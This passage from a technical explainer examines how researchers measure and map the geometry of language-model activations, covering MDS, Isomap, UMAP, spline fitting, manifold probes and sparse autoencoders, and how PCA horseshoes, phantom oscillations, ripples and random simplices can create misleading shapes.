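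The proof is convincing, but it applies only to the dimension at infinitely small scales. A strip 1 unit long and 0.001 wide is strictly two-dimensional, but a few hundred random points on it would give an estimate of about 1. If a layer made the strip much wider, the estimate would rise to 2, reflecting the real change in width even though the true dimension stayed the same. Schulte and Rügamer found that the estimates in their data closely followed a measure of how evenly the variance is spread across PCA components, and they propose treating the estimates as a sign of that spread. On this reading, a change in the estimate from layer to layer can be informative, but an estimate of 20 isn't enough to conclude that a layer has 20 dimensions.

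### Maps that keep straight-line distances

Researchers also map the points, because the dimension alone doesn't show whether they form a ring, a V or separate clumps. The main choice of method is between PCA, which finds the flat space that contains a curved surface, and non-linear methods, which can find the surface itself but may fail if its shape is complicated (Chung and Abbott, 2021, *Neural population geometry*).

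Five points arranged in a V show the difference between straight-line distance and distance along a shape. The V's two arms have length 1 and meet at a right angle, with one point at the vertex, one halfway along each arm, and one at each tip. The tips are 1.41 apart in a straight line and 2 apart along the V.

Classical multidimensional scaling (MDS) starts from a table of distances between all pairs of points and looks for coordinates that reproduce them. It needs no activations, so it also works with distances such as classifier accuracy or people's judgements of similarity. The calculation has three steps:

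1. Square every distance.
2. Double-centre the table. From each squared distance, subtract the average of its row and the average of its column, add the average of the whole table, and multiply by −½. In matrix form, B = −½ J D² J, where D² contains the squared distances and J = I − (1/n)11ᵀ is the matrix that subtracts an average.
3. Find the eigenvectors of B with the largest eigenvalues. Each one, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives the points' positions along one axis of the map.

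Double-centring converts distances into dot products between points, measured from the centre of the cloud. For the two tips of the V, the squared distance is 2, the row and column averages are both 0.9, and the overall average is 0.64, so their entry in B is −½ (2 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.64) = −0.42. B has two non-zero eigenvalues, 1.25 and 0.35, so a two-dimensional map reproduces the V exactly. When the distances are straight-line, as they are here, MDS gives the same picture as PCA.

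The formula also confirms the result for equally distant points. If every distance is *a*, then B = (a²/2) J, which has *n* − 1 eigenvalues of a²/2 and one of zero. A two-dimensional map of such a cloud keeps two arbitrary directions and discards the rest.

Some eigenvalues are negative if no real arrangement of points could produce the "distances". Using classifier accuracies as distances, Choi and Weber usually found one or two negative eigenvalues at each layer, but these made up less than 1% of the total in nearly all the layers that separated the emotions.

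### Maps that follow the shape

Isomap, which Tenenbaum introduced in 1997, replaces straight-line distances with distances along the cloud, called geodesic distances. It links each point to its *k* nearest neighbours and sets each link's length to the straight-line distance between the two points. It then finds the shortest path through the links between every pair of points and applies classical MDS to the path lengths. The resulting map preserves these lengths, which are estimates of the geodesic distances.

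On the V with *k* = 2, the shortest path between the tips goes through the vertex and has length 2. All the path lengths fit on a straight line, so B has a single non-zero eigenvalue and Isomap unrolls the V into five evenly spaced points from −1 to 1. With *k* = 3, each tip is also linked to the middle of the opposite arm, so the shortest path skips the vertex and has length 1.62. With *k* = 4, the tips are linked directly, the distance is 1.41, and Isomap gives the same map as MDS. If *k* is too small, a cloud can break into pieces with no path between them. With 20 emotions, the range of *k* between too few links and too many is narrow, so a map that keeps its shape over several values of *k* is much more persuasive than a map from a single value.

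Path distances can contain information that straight-line distances miss. Xu and colleagues took one character, a second that behaved similarly and a third that behaved very differently, and checked whether the similar pair's activations were closer together. In Llama-3.1-8B, straight-line distance was right 62.1% of the time and Isomap's path distance 65.8%, where guessing would give 50%. The gain was small but about the same in the other two models, and it comes from about 2,000 points, far more than any list of emotions provides.

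UMAP, which McInnes, Healy and Melville published in 2018, almost entirely ignores long distances. It also starts by linking each point to its *k* nearest neighbours. The link to the nearest neighbour gets a weight of 1, and links to more distant neighbours get smaller weights. UMAP sets how quickly the weights fall with distance separately for each point, so that points in sparse and dense regions have about the same total weight. It then combines the two weights for each pair, one in each direction, into a single weight. Finally, it places the points in a rough initial layout and moves them repeatedly, pulling linked points together in proportion to their weight and pushing randomly chosen pairs apart.

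The finished map mostly preserves which points are close neighbours, but the gaps between groups, the size of a group and the angle between two arms are not reliable. On the V with *k* = 2, the layout is computed from links along the two arms. These links contain no information about the right angle, so UMAP might draw the arms as a straight line, a bend or an arc. Its maps are good for spotting groups, but they are weak evidence that the data form a V or a circle.

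### Scoring a map

Trustworthiness, which Venna and Kaski proposed in 2001, checks whether neighbours on the map are also neighbours in the original data. For each point, take its *k* nearest neighbours on the map. Any that were not among its *k* nearest originally are false neighbours. If a false neighbour was originally the r-th nearest, it adds a penalty of r − k. For *n* points, with *k* less than half of *n*,

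T = 1 − 2 × (sum of penalties) / (n k (2n − 3k − 1))

A map without false neighbours scores 1. Suppose someone maps the V onto a line by keeping only each point's distance from the vertex. The two tips then coincide, as do the two midpoints. With *k* = 1, each tip's nearest neighbour on the line is the other tip, which was originally its fourth nearest, so each tip has a penalty of 3. Each midpoint likewise has a penalty of 2. The penalties total 10, so the score is 1 − 20/30 = 0.33.

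Isomap's unrolled V and the exact two-dimensional V both score 1 on the same test. Trustworthiness is therefore good at detecting a map that folds separate regions together, but it is a poor measure of the larger shape. Choi and Weber also used trustworthiness to choose the number of neighbours for Isomap and UMAP. This gives those methods a slight advantage over MDS, which has no such setting, when the same score is used to compare them.

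Procrustes alignment compares a map with a target layout of the same items, such as human ratings of valence and arousal. It moves both layouts so that their centres coincide, then rotates (and if necessary reflects) the map and scales it uniformly to bring each item as close as possible to its counterpart. The score is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared remaining gaps) / (sum of squared distances of the target points from their centre)

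An R² of 1 means that the two layouts have the same shape, but layouts with a high R² can still differ greatly. For example, the unrolled V, a straight line, fits the real V with an R² of 0.78. If the V's horizontal axis were valence and its vertical axis arousal, the line would contain no information about arousal except the order of the points along the arms. An R² for valence and arousal together should therefore be reported with a separate R² for each. Small sets of points can also fit well by chance, so the score should be checked with a permutation test.

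Researchers can compare two spaces without drawing a map by comparing their distance matrices. They list the distance between every pair of items in each space and correlate the two lists, usually by rank. Twenty emotions give 190 pairs, and 171 give 14,535. The spaces can have different numbers of dimensions, so this method can compare two models, or a model's activations with human ratings. Choi and Weber's Procrustes test required a two-dimensional map first.

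The large number of pairs makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because each of the 20 emotions appears in 19 pairs and one badly estimated centroid therefore affects 19 distances. A permutation test should shuffle the emotion names rather than the individual distances, since shuffling names keeps these dependencies intact. Rank correlation is also insensitive to bending. The ten distances within the V and the ten within its unrolled version have a rank correlation of 0.99, so a near-perfect rank correlation between two distance matrices cannot establish whether the emotions lie along a V or a straight line.

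## How is a curve or surface fitted through the cloud?

To measure distances along a curve or steer a model along it, researchers need to know where the curve runs between data points. Dimension estimates and maps don't provide this, so researchers fit a curve, usually through centroids. Wurgaft and colleagues did this for the days of the week in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Their method illustrates which parts of a fitted shape come from the data and which come from the researcher's choices.

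### A curve through seven days

The prompts are questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?", with seven starting days and increments of one to seven, which makes 49. Wurgaft and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32, shortly before the model answers. The fit has four steps:

1. Apply PCA to the activations and keep 64 components. (The 49 weekday prompts span at most 48 dimensions, so here the step discards nothing.)
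2. Average the activations of all prompts with the same correct answer. "Two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count towards Wednesday.
3. Give each centroid a position along the curve. For weekdays, this is the centroid's angle in the plane of PC1 and PC2.
4. Run a periodic cubic spline through the centroids in that order.

A cubic spline is a chain of curve pieces. Between the centroids of two neighbouring days, each coordinate is a cubic polynomial a + bt + ct² + dt³, where t is the position along the curve. Neighbouring pieces must meet at the centroid with the same slope and second derivative, so the joins are smooth. In a periodic spline, this also holds where the last day meets the first, which closes the loop.

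These rules determine exactly one curve. Seven pieces with four coefficients each give 28 unknowns per coordinate. Each piece must pass through its two centroids, which gives 14 equations, and the seven joins give 14 more. The resulting curve passes through every centroid, wherever the centroids are.

A perfect fit at the centroids is therefore no evidence for the curve. If the seven centroids lay on a perfect circle, the spline would stay within about 0.2% of that circle even if no activation ever fell between two days. Gupta and colleagues give evidence, discussed later with steering, that the days behave as seven separate states. A fairer test would leave out some centroids, fit the curve to the rest and measure how close it comes to the ones left out. Seven days are too few for this, but Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted curves to 12 months, 24 letters and 91 ages.

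They again ordered the months of the year by their angle in the PCA plane. For letters and ages, they supplied the true order and used a natural spline, an open curve whose second derivative is zero at both ends.

### A second curve, through the model's answers

Wurgaft and colleagues then fitted a curve to the model's outputs. For each prompt, they recorded the probability of each day's name and put the remaining probability into an eighth category, "other". They averaged these distributions by correct answer, as they had done with the activations.

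Straight-line distance is a poor way to compare probabilities, so they first took the square root of each one. The squares of the new coordinates add up to 1, which places every distribution on a sphere of radius 1. The Hellinger distance between distributions p and q is the straight-line distance between their square roots, scaled so that it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap:

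d(p, q) = |√p − √q| / √2

Suppose one distribution gives Wednesday 64% and Thursday 36%, and another gives them 36% and 64%. The square roots are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and the Hellinger distance between the distributions is 0.2. Because the squares of the coordinates add up to 1, the points lie on a sphere. A spline fitted directly between them would pass beneath the sphere's surface, where the squares add up to less than 1. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore projected the points onto a flat space that touches the sphere, fitted the spline there and mapped it back.

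Taking the square root magnifies changes in small probabilities. A rise from 0 to 1% moves a coordinate by 0.1, while a rise from 50% to 51% moves it by only 0.007. Small probabilities matter here because the model puts most of its probability on one day and most of the rest on that day's neighbours, and that remainder arranges the answers in a loop.

It also means that straight-line distances between answers soon stop growing. If the model gave the right day 90% and each neighbour 5%, the Hellinger distance would be 0.76 for days one step apart, 0.97 for two steps and 1 for three. The length of the path through each day in turn keeps growing, because it is the sum of the steps.

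### How much does a correlation of 0.99 show?

Wurgaft and colleagues measured the distances between pairs of points along the activation curve and along the output curve, and correlated the two. They also correlated straight-line distances between activations with distances along the output curve. They concluded that the two curves are approximately isometric, meaning that distances on one are proportional to distances on the other. The last column of the table is a baseline calculated from invented curves whose points are in the same order but have opposite spacing.

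| Task | Centroids | Along both curves | Straight line against output curve | Invented curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Months | 12 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Letters | 24 | 0.999 | 0.71 | 0.996 |
| Ages | 91 | 0.999 | 0.36 | 0.9998 |

An example with five values, A to E, shows how the baseline works. The gaps between neighbours are 1, 2, 1 and 2 on one curve and 2, 1, 2 and 1 on the other, so the gaps have a correlation of −1. But on both curves A and C are 3 apart and A and E are 6 apart, and no distance differs by more than 1 between the curves. Over all ten pairs, the distances have a correlation of 21/24, or about 0.88.

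The figures in the table come from the same alternating gaps. The loop of seven days has an odd number of gaps, so one gap is 1.5 on both curves. The correlation rises with the number of values because long distances are sums of many gaps, so the differences cancel.

For letters and ages, a shared order is enough to explain a correlation of about 0.999. The weekdays' 0.99 is well above their baseline of 0.83, but that baseline assumes some gaps are twice as wide as others, which is probably too extreme for weekdays. Gupta and colleagues, using the same model with other prompts, found neighbouring days between 44° and 60° apart around the ring. Two loops with gaps that uneven would have a correlation of about 0.96 if the wide gaps in one lined up with the narrow gaps in the other, and 0.98 if the gaps were unrelated. Only the months are clearly below the baseline, so their two loops probably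 differ in spacing over longer stretches, and it seems too generous to call them isometric.

The baseline uses only centroids, while the published figures for weekdays, months and letters also include points on the splines between centroids. For weekdays, Wurgaft and colleagues added four points between each pair of days, so 84 of the 91 points are interpolated. They left out pairs of points on the same stretch between two centroids because these would inflate the correlation. Leaving them out is sensible, but it can't remove the effect of a shared order, because all distances along a curve are sums of the same few gaps.

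The comparison with straight lines is less favourable to the curves than it looks, because it sets a straight-line distance against a path length. If all 91 age centroids were equally far apart, in both the activations and the outputs, straight-line distances would contain no information about age. Yet curves through the centroids in any shared order would have roughly equal gaps, so path lengths on the two curves would match almost perfectly, even with the ages in alphabetical order. The real distances are unlikely to be this uniform, but near-equal distances would produce the results found for ages, 0.999 for the curves against 0.36 for straight lines. Refitting both curves with the values shuffled into the same random order would show how much of the correlation depends on the true order.

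### Surfaces

A concept with two coordinates needs a surface. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned nouns such as "film" and "rain" to the nodes of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a random walk of 2,048 words over it, from which the model learns which words can follow which. They fitted a thin-plate spline to the resulting centroids. This is the surface that passes through all the points with the least total bending, and each of its activation coordinates has the form

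f(u) = a₀ + a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + Σ wᵢ rᵢ² log rᵢ

where u is a position on the grid and rᵢ is its distance from node i. Distances along the activation and output surfaces had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.90 for straight lines. On a 9 × 9 cylinder the figures were 0.99 and 0.81.

Before fitting the surface, the researcher must give each centroid two grid coordinates. For emotions, the obvious choice would be human ratings of valence and arousal. The surface would then have valence and arousal as its coordinates whatever the activations looked like, so its existence wouldn't be evidence that the model uses them.

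### Why path lengths might reflect concepts

The theory of Modell and colleagues gives a reason to measure distances along a curve at all. It assumes that the cosine similarity between two nearby points depends only on the distance d between the values they represent, and falls as d grows. For small d, the similarity is then about 1 − cd² for some constant c. For vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so

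straight-line distance ≈ √(2c) · d

Each small step along a path is √(2c) times as long as the corresponding step in the concept, so the same ratio holds for the whole path. This result doesn't depend on the similarity between distant points, which may level off or even rise again.

The important assumption is that c is the same everywhere. It wasn't for the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, where recent years were further apart along the curve than early ones. Modell and colleagues then replaced the calendar year with the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when OpenAI released the model. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901, and distances had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the curve.

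Modell and colleagues chose a logarithmic scale after distances in calendar years had failed to fit. The scale is plausible, since a model may well need to distinguish recent years more finely, but some scale will always fit, because one can define the distance between two years as the length of the curve between them. The theory is testable only if the researcher fixes the concept's distances in advance. Modell and colleagues name emotions as a concept for which a reasonable starting hypothesis may be hard to find.

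Distances between years on the calendar scale and on the logarithmic scale have a correlation of about 0.93, despite the sixfold stretch. The correlation of 0.999 for ages therefore rules out a stretch of this kind between the activation and output curves, but it doesn't rule out mismatches between individual gaps.

Modell and colleagues measured paths through neighbouring points, as Isomap does, instead of fitting a spline. This lets the data determine the path, but they warn of "enormous errors" when a wrong link creates a shortcut, and say researchers often have to remove links by hand.

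### Scoring rival shapes

A spline shows what one shape would look like but doesn't test whether another would fit better. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) compares shapes directly. It defines each shape by a rule for the distance between two labels. For example, if the dates of a year are numbered from 0 to 1, the distance between 1 January and 31 December is 1 on a line, 0 on a circle, and 1 if every date is a separate cluster.

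For each rule, the method looks for a linear map W from activations to three dimensions that reproduces the distances d(i, j). It then scores the map on texts that it did not use for the fit:

stress = Σ (|Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ| − d(i, j))² / Σ d(i, j)²

A score of zero is a perfect match. Tiblias and colleagues tried seven rules, including ones for semicircles and logarithmic lines, on dates, durations, times of day and similar concepts in several models. Calendar dates, for example, formed a clear circle. They warn that different shapes often get similar scores, so they repeated the comparison over many splits of the data and tested whether the best shape's lead was reliable.

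The shapes must be scored on new texts because W is so flexible. With fewer texts than activation coordinates, a linear map can usually place every text exactly where any rule requires, so every shape would fit the original texts with zero error. For emotions, the test would have to hold out whole emotions as well. If stories about fear appear in both halves of the data, W can learn to put fear wherever the rule requires, and the new fear stories will mostly land there too. The method also needs numerical labels, and it can only find the best of the shapes it is given.

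### Separating a concept from everything else

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) models an activation as x = φ(z) + η, where z is the concept's value, φ(z) is the corresponding point on the manifold, and η is the rest of the activation. The aim is to recover φ.

An ordinary linear probe for release dates would predict the year itself. Modell's Manifold Probe instead searches for the function of the year that a weighted sum of the activation can predict best. It chooses a function f, weights w and a constant b to minimise

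Σ (f(zᵢ) − w · xᵢ − b)² + a penalty for large weights + a penalty for a wiggly f

The function must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, since otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect but useless answer. The probe then finds a second function uncorrelated with the first, then a third, and so on. A final regression finds the direction u in activation space that goes with each function, and the manifold is φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

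Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books and 17,381 places in the United States, and held back half of each set for testing. For time, the most predictable function was almost exactly the year. For places, the most predictable function was easier to predict than either latitude or longitude, so the usual coordinates were not the ones most clearly present in the activations. After a rotation to make them easier to interpret, five functions of time separated the decades. On the held-back works, the activations explained 34–44% of the variance of each function.

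Unlike the spline, this curve doesn't have to pass through every centroid, and it can be tested on its predictions for new examples. However, the method makes the strong assumption that z and η are independent. If an emotion tends to occur with a particular topic, as gratitude may on Reddit, the probe will include the topic in the manifold. Modell estimates that the largest models might require tens of thousands of examples. Anthropic's 205,200 stories would be enough, but they contain only 171 emotions, and each emotion would again need coordinates such as valence and arousal.

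### Fitting without labelled centroids

In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder to avoid needing a label for each prompt or an order for the days. One network, the encoder, compresses each activation to a few numbers (seven for weekdays), and another, the decoder, reconstructs the activation from them. Training pushes the straight-line distance between two compressed points to equal the Hellinger distance between the model's outputs for the two prompts. A path between two activations then counts as short if the compressed numbers change little along it.

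The researcher still has to list the words whose probabilities are used, such as the seven day names. Because the encoder learns its distances from the outputs, a match between its geometry and the outputs is no longer a finding. A version for emotions would need a list of emotion words and would describe how the model distributes probability among them.

It is also unclear how much the learned curve contributes. When Oozeer and colleagues kept the encoder within 64 PCA dimensions, steering with it worked no better than steering along a straight line, whether the encoder was trained on output distances or activation distances. The version that worked replaced all 4,096 coordinates of the activation. They have not yet compared it with a straight line in the full space, which might work as well.

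Sparse autoencoders require even less from the researcher. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. A single straight direction cannot describe a curved shape, but a group of them can. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways:

- **Capture:** a few features span the flat space that contains the shape, and all of them are active at every point on it.
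- **Shattering:** each feature covers its own small region, like a tile.
- **Dilution:** many features cover overlapping regions of different sizes.

Real language models mostly show dilution. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by the same team, gives the example of temperature in Llama 3.1 8B, where one feature responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat.

Bhalla and colleagues find such groups by recording which features are active for each text and estimating how strongly the features in each pair promote or suppress each other. They then group features with strong links of either kind. The suppressing links matter because features for cold and heat belong to one scale but rarely occur together, so a search for features that are active at the same time would miss the connection. On artificial data with known shapes, such as spheres and Möbius strips, the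 groups matched the true shapes.

Of these methods, only this one could find an arrangement of emotions that nobody had thought of. But the researcher still has to decide which groups are meaningful, and a search through thousands of features will produce some attractive shapes by chance. Bhalla and colleagues are cautious about the word "manifold", which they describe as partly convention and "partly hope".

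### Unequal spread or curvature?

Straight-line distance can be misleading even if a cloud is flat. If the points vary widely in one direction and little in another, a difference of 1 is trivial in the first direction but large in the second. Mahalanobis distance accounts for this: it divides the difference along each principal direction by the standard deviation in that direction before computing the distance. If the standard deviations are 4 and 1, a move of 4 along the wide direction counts the same as a move of 1 along the narrow one.

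Xu and colleagues included this correction when they tested whether characters that behave alike are also closer in activation space. The figures are the percentage of cases in which each distance was correct.

| Distance | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 62.1 | 61.5 | 60.8 |
| Corrected for spread (Mahalanobis) | 64.3 | 63.9 | 63.0 |
| Path through neighbours (Isomap) | 65.8 | 65.1 | 64.3 |
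| Path, with each step corrected for local spread | 68.2 | 67.0 | 65.9 |

Comparing each method with the straight line shows more clearly what each correction adds. In Llama, correcting for spread (Mahalanobis) adds 2.2 points, following a path (Isomap) adds 3.7, and doing both adds 6.1, close to the sum. The other two models show much the same pattern, which is good evidence that the two corrections capture different things. Xu and colleagues instead attribute the difference between Mahalanobis and Isomap to curvature, but Isomap replaces the correction for spread rather than adding to it.

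The evidence is weaker that the second of them is curvature. Paths through neighbours also avoid empty regions, so they can differ from straight lines even in a flat cloud if it is clumpy. The size of the gain is also uncertain. Without its spread correction, Xu and colleagues' own path method scored 63.8 in Llama, two points below Isomap, although both methods then add up ordinary distances between neighbours.

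The full comparison would be difficult to repeat for emotions. Xu and colleagues estimate the local spread around each character from its 75 to 115 nearest neighbours, using five for every intrinsic dimension. There are only 171 emotion centroids, so that many neighbours would include roughly half of them or more, and the estimate would no longer be local.

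## When does the method create the shape?

A spline fitted through centroids produces a curve wherever the centroids lie. Maps and dimension estimates can mislead in less obvious ways. For example, PCA can turn a single ordering into an arch, and a few unrelated concepts can form a neat geometric figure. Often the plot shows the activations accurately, and the mistake is to assume that the model represents one of the plot's axes, loops or gaps.

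### One ordering that looks like two dimensions

Suppose a model arranges emotions along a single line from misery to delight, with positions x from 0 to 1. The similarity between two emotions depends only on the gap between them and falls as the gap grows. PCA and classical MDS both compute eigenvectors of the table of similarities. An eigenvector is a pattern of values, one per emotion, such that replacing each value with the similarity-weighted sum of all the values multiplies the whole pattern by a constant.

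Cosine waves have this property. For two points at the same distance d on either side of x,

cos(a(x − d)) + cos(a(x + d)) = 2 cos(ad) · cos(ax)

The right-hand side is the value at x times a factor that doesn't depend on x. This is true for every gap d, so it is also true for a weighted sum over all gaps. Points near the ends have neighbours on only one side, which roughly limits the waves to those that are flat at both ends: cos(πx), cos(2πx), cos(3πx) and so on. The slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues because they give similar emotions similar values, which reinforce each other.

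PC1 is therefore roughly cos(πx) and PC2 roughly cos(2πx). Since cos(2a) = 2cos²(a) − 1, PC2 is about 2 × PC1² − 1, apart from the scale of the axes. Plotting PC2 against PC1 gives a parabola, even though the emotions differ in only one respect.

Statisticians call this the horseshoe effect. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, worked out the case in which similarity falls exponentially with distance. The components are sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½)), close to the rough version's frequencies of 3.14 and 6.28. The small difference bends the tips inwards, so PC2 is not exactly a quadratic function of PC1. Their formulas give PC1 about 52% of the variance and PC2 about 18%, so a sizeable second component is not evidence of a second variable.

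The effect depends on similarity levelling off at long range. If the distances were exactly proportional to the gaps, MDS would return a straight line. Many measures do level off, including the classifier accuracies that Choi and Weber used as distances between emotions.

Diaconis and colleagues started from the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives in 2005. They measured the distance between two members by how often they voted differently over 669 roll calls. A map built from these distances showed two horseshoes, one for each party. The first component separated the parties, and the next two mainly ordered the members within each. That order broadly matched ratings of how liberal the members were, so it reflected real political differences even though the bend had no political meaning.

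Emotions are especially prone to this problem. Five emotions evenly spaced from misery to delight would have PC2 values of about 1, 0, −1, 0 and 1. If people rated their arousal in a symmetrical V, as 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, these PC2 values would correlate perfectly with arousal, even though the model in this example has no information about arousal. A V-shaped emotion map could arise this way.

A researcher can test for a real arousal axis by comparing emotions with similar valence but different arousal. On Russell's circle, "tense" and "sleepy" are both close to neutral in valence but almost opposite in arousal. A horseshoe built from valence alone would put them in nearly the same place, while a real arousal axis would separate them. With more emotions, a researcher can predict PC2 from PC1 and its square, then check whether arousal ratings explain any of the remaining variation in PC2.

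### Phantom oscillations

The same mathematics applies to anything that changes gradually over time. Shinn (2023) showed that PCA produces wave-like components from data without oscillations, and called these "phantom oscillations". In a commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) describe two causes, smoothness and small shifts in timing.

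Smoothness works as in the horseshoe, because neighbouring moments are similar and distant ones are not. Shifts work differently. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives an example in which every neuron produces the same bump of activity z(t), multiplied by its own strength aᵢ. Data of this kind have one dimension. But if neuron i responds slightly early, by a time τᵢ, its activity is

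aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t)

where z′ is the slope of the bump. PCA now finds a second component shaped like the slope, which goes up and then down. The neurons still share one signal, and the extra component records only their differences in timing. Coordinates of a language model that react to the same turn in a story a few tokens apart could produce the same pattern.

In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict properties of atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons. The vectors for these numbers formed a helix in the first three components. To check whether the helix was a phantom, they looked for structure that the usual phantom pattern would not explain. In that pattern, each component has its own frequency, and slower waves explain more variance. Among other things, they found a split between even and odd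 proton numbers. This is good evidence of real structure, because smoothness alone makes neighbouring numbers similar and would not separate 50 from 51.

They also kept only the leading components of the activations, set the rest to zero, and found that the network retained most of its accuracy. This shows that the leading components matter for the task, but it doesn't establish that the helix does, since any other arrangement in the same subspace could give the same result. They tested the helix more directly by changing its shape. Lengthening it shifted the predicted binding energies by a constant, and widening it made the predictions curve more sharply.

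### Ripples

A curve can also acquire extra bends when it has to fit into few dimensions. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track how many characters are already on the line. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six components held 95% of their variance.

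The similarities along this curve have an odd pattern. Neighbouring counts are similar, counts further apart have negative similarity, and counts further apart still have positive similarity again. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing, and they explain it with an idealised ring of 150 points in which each point is similar only to its closest neighbours. Plotted against the angle θ between two points, the similarity is a narrow peak at zero. Such a peak is a sum of many waves: a constant, cos θ, cos 2θ, cos 3θ and so on. The constant takes up one dimension and each wave takes two, so five dimensions have room only for the constant and the two slowest waves. For a very narrow peak, this leaves approximately

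similarity(θ) = (1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

The resulting similarity is 1 at 0°, 0 at 72° and −0.25 at about 104°, then rises to 0.2 at 180°. Points on opposite sides of the ring have therefore become slightly similar, although nothing connects them.

Either the researcher or the model can compress a curve into fewer dimensions. If a researcher projects a high-dimensional curve onto three components, the ripples may exist only in the plot. The researcher can check by computing the similarities from the full activations, before any projection. Gurnee and colleagues found ringing in the similarities between average activations, between trained probes, and between features learned without labels. Together with the 95% figure, this makes it likely that the model itself represents the counts in only a few dimensions.

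The packing is useful to the model because a winding curve separates the 150 counts while keeping their vectors similar in length. On a straight line, the last vector would have to be far longer than the first for the counts to remain distinguishable despite noise. The model can also rotate a curve, which it couldn't do with a single number. One of its attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) rotates the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, and the head therefore responds when the line is nearly full. Before the rotation, the cosine similarity between counts and widths is at most about 0.25; afterwards, the best matches are close to 1.

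Interventions support this account. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the leading components of the curve, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for a different count, within the six dimensions, this changed whether the model predicted a line break.

The model uses the curve, and the ripples are a side effect of fitting it into a small space. The step that turns attention scores into weights largely suppresses the ripples. A mild similarity between two distant emotions may also be a ripple of this kind, so interpreting it requires other evidence.

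### Unrelated concepts that form neat figures

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The dot product of two random vectors of length 1 in n dimensions has mean zero and variance 1/n, so it is usually close to zero when n is large. This makes the distances between such vectors nearly equal. In 4,096 dimensions, about 95% of the distances fall between 1.39 and 1.44. Unrelated vectors therefore come close to forming a regular simplex, a figure whose corners are all equally far apart, such as an equilateral triangle.

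A prize-winning 2024 workshop paper reported that categories such as mammals, birds and fish form simplices in Google's Gemma, and that concepts in a hierarchy have perpendicular directions. The blog post *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* applied the same code to five nonsense categories of roughly a hundred random words each. These also formed a simplex and had perpendicular directions.

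The post then tested six categories of emotion. Joy and sadness came out perpendicular, although we would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. This part of the test is rougher, because ChatGPT wrote the word lists, and "displeasure" and "disdain" appear under both anger and disgust. The code also rescales the space so that the model's output vectors vary equally in every direction, which may have weakened a real opposition between joy and sadness.

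The nonsense test is a strong argument against treating a simplex as evidence of meaningful categories. The model may still have such categories, but finding a simplex doesn't establish that it does. Departures from the simplex are more informative. If fear and anxiety are much closer together than average, and joy and sadness much further apart, random directions are a poor explanation.

### Gaps, small samples and large coordinates

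Many impressive clusters come from UMAP. Suppose someone maps 20 stories about joy and 20 about grief, and each story's ten nearest neighbours are all in its own group. Moving the groups a hundred times further apart would not change UMAP's links between neighbours or the weights of those links, so we can't infer the width of the gap in the activations from its width on the map. Tripling the spread of the grief stories would not change the weights either, so the two groups would still look about the same size.

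When each point is linked to only a few neighbours, even an evenly spread cloud can break into clumps, because chance leaves some regions with few links. Researchers should therefore repeat the map with different random seeds and numbers of neighbours, and use the original activations to measure any interesting gap.

Small samples also distort estimates of dimension, which can create an apparent difference between models. By the approximate rule from Chun and colleagues, a true participation ratio of 50 would be estimated at about 14 with 20 emotions and about 12 with 16. Choi and Weber had 20 emotions for Gemma and 16 for Mistral, so two models with identical geometry would have received different estimates. The simplest remedy is to use the same emotions for both models. It also helps to test the estimator on artificial data with a known dimension and the same number of points.

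A few very large coordinates can dominate both PCA and cosine similarity. If 4,095 coordinates have a variance of 1 and one has a standard deviation of 100, that one accounts for 71% of the total variance, and PC1 will point almost exactly along it. A large coordinate that hardly varies can inflate cosine similarity. If its value is 300 in every activation and the other coordinates vary around zero with a variance of 1, any two activations have a cosine similarity of about 0.96, whatever the texts were about. Subtracting the average activation fixes the second problem but not the first. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few values in language models are as much as 100,000 times larger than others.

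Brain researchers have the same difficulty with sensors that record unusually strong signals. Hadid, Abdelhedi and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Trajectories*, recommend rescaling the signals when the aim is to stop a few from dominating, but not when differences in strength are meaningful. The same caution seems right for activations, because a large coordinate may well affect the model's computation. A shape that appears with and without rescaling doesn't depend on that choice. If removing three coordinates makes a shape disappear, the finding is about those coordinates.

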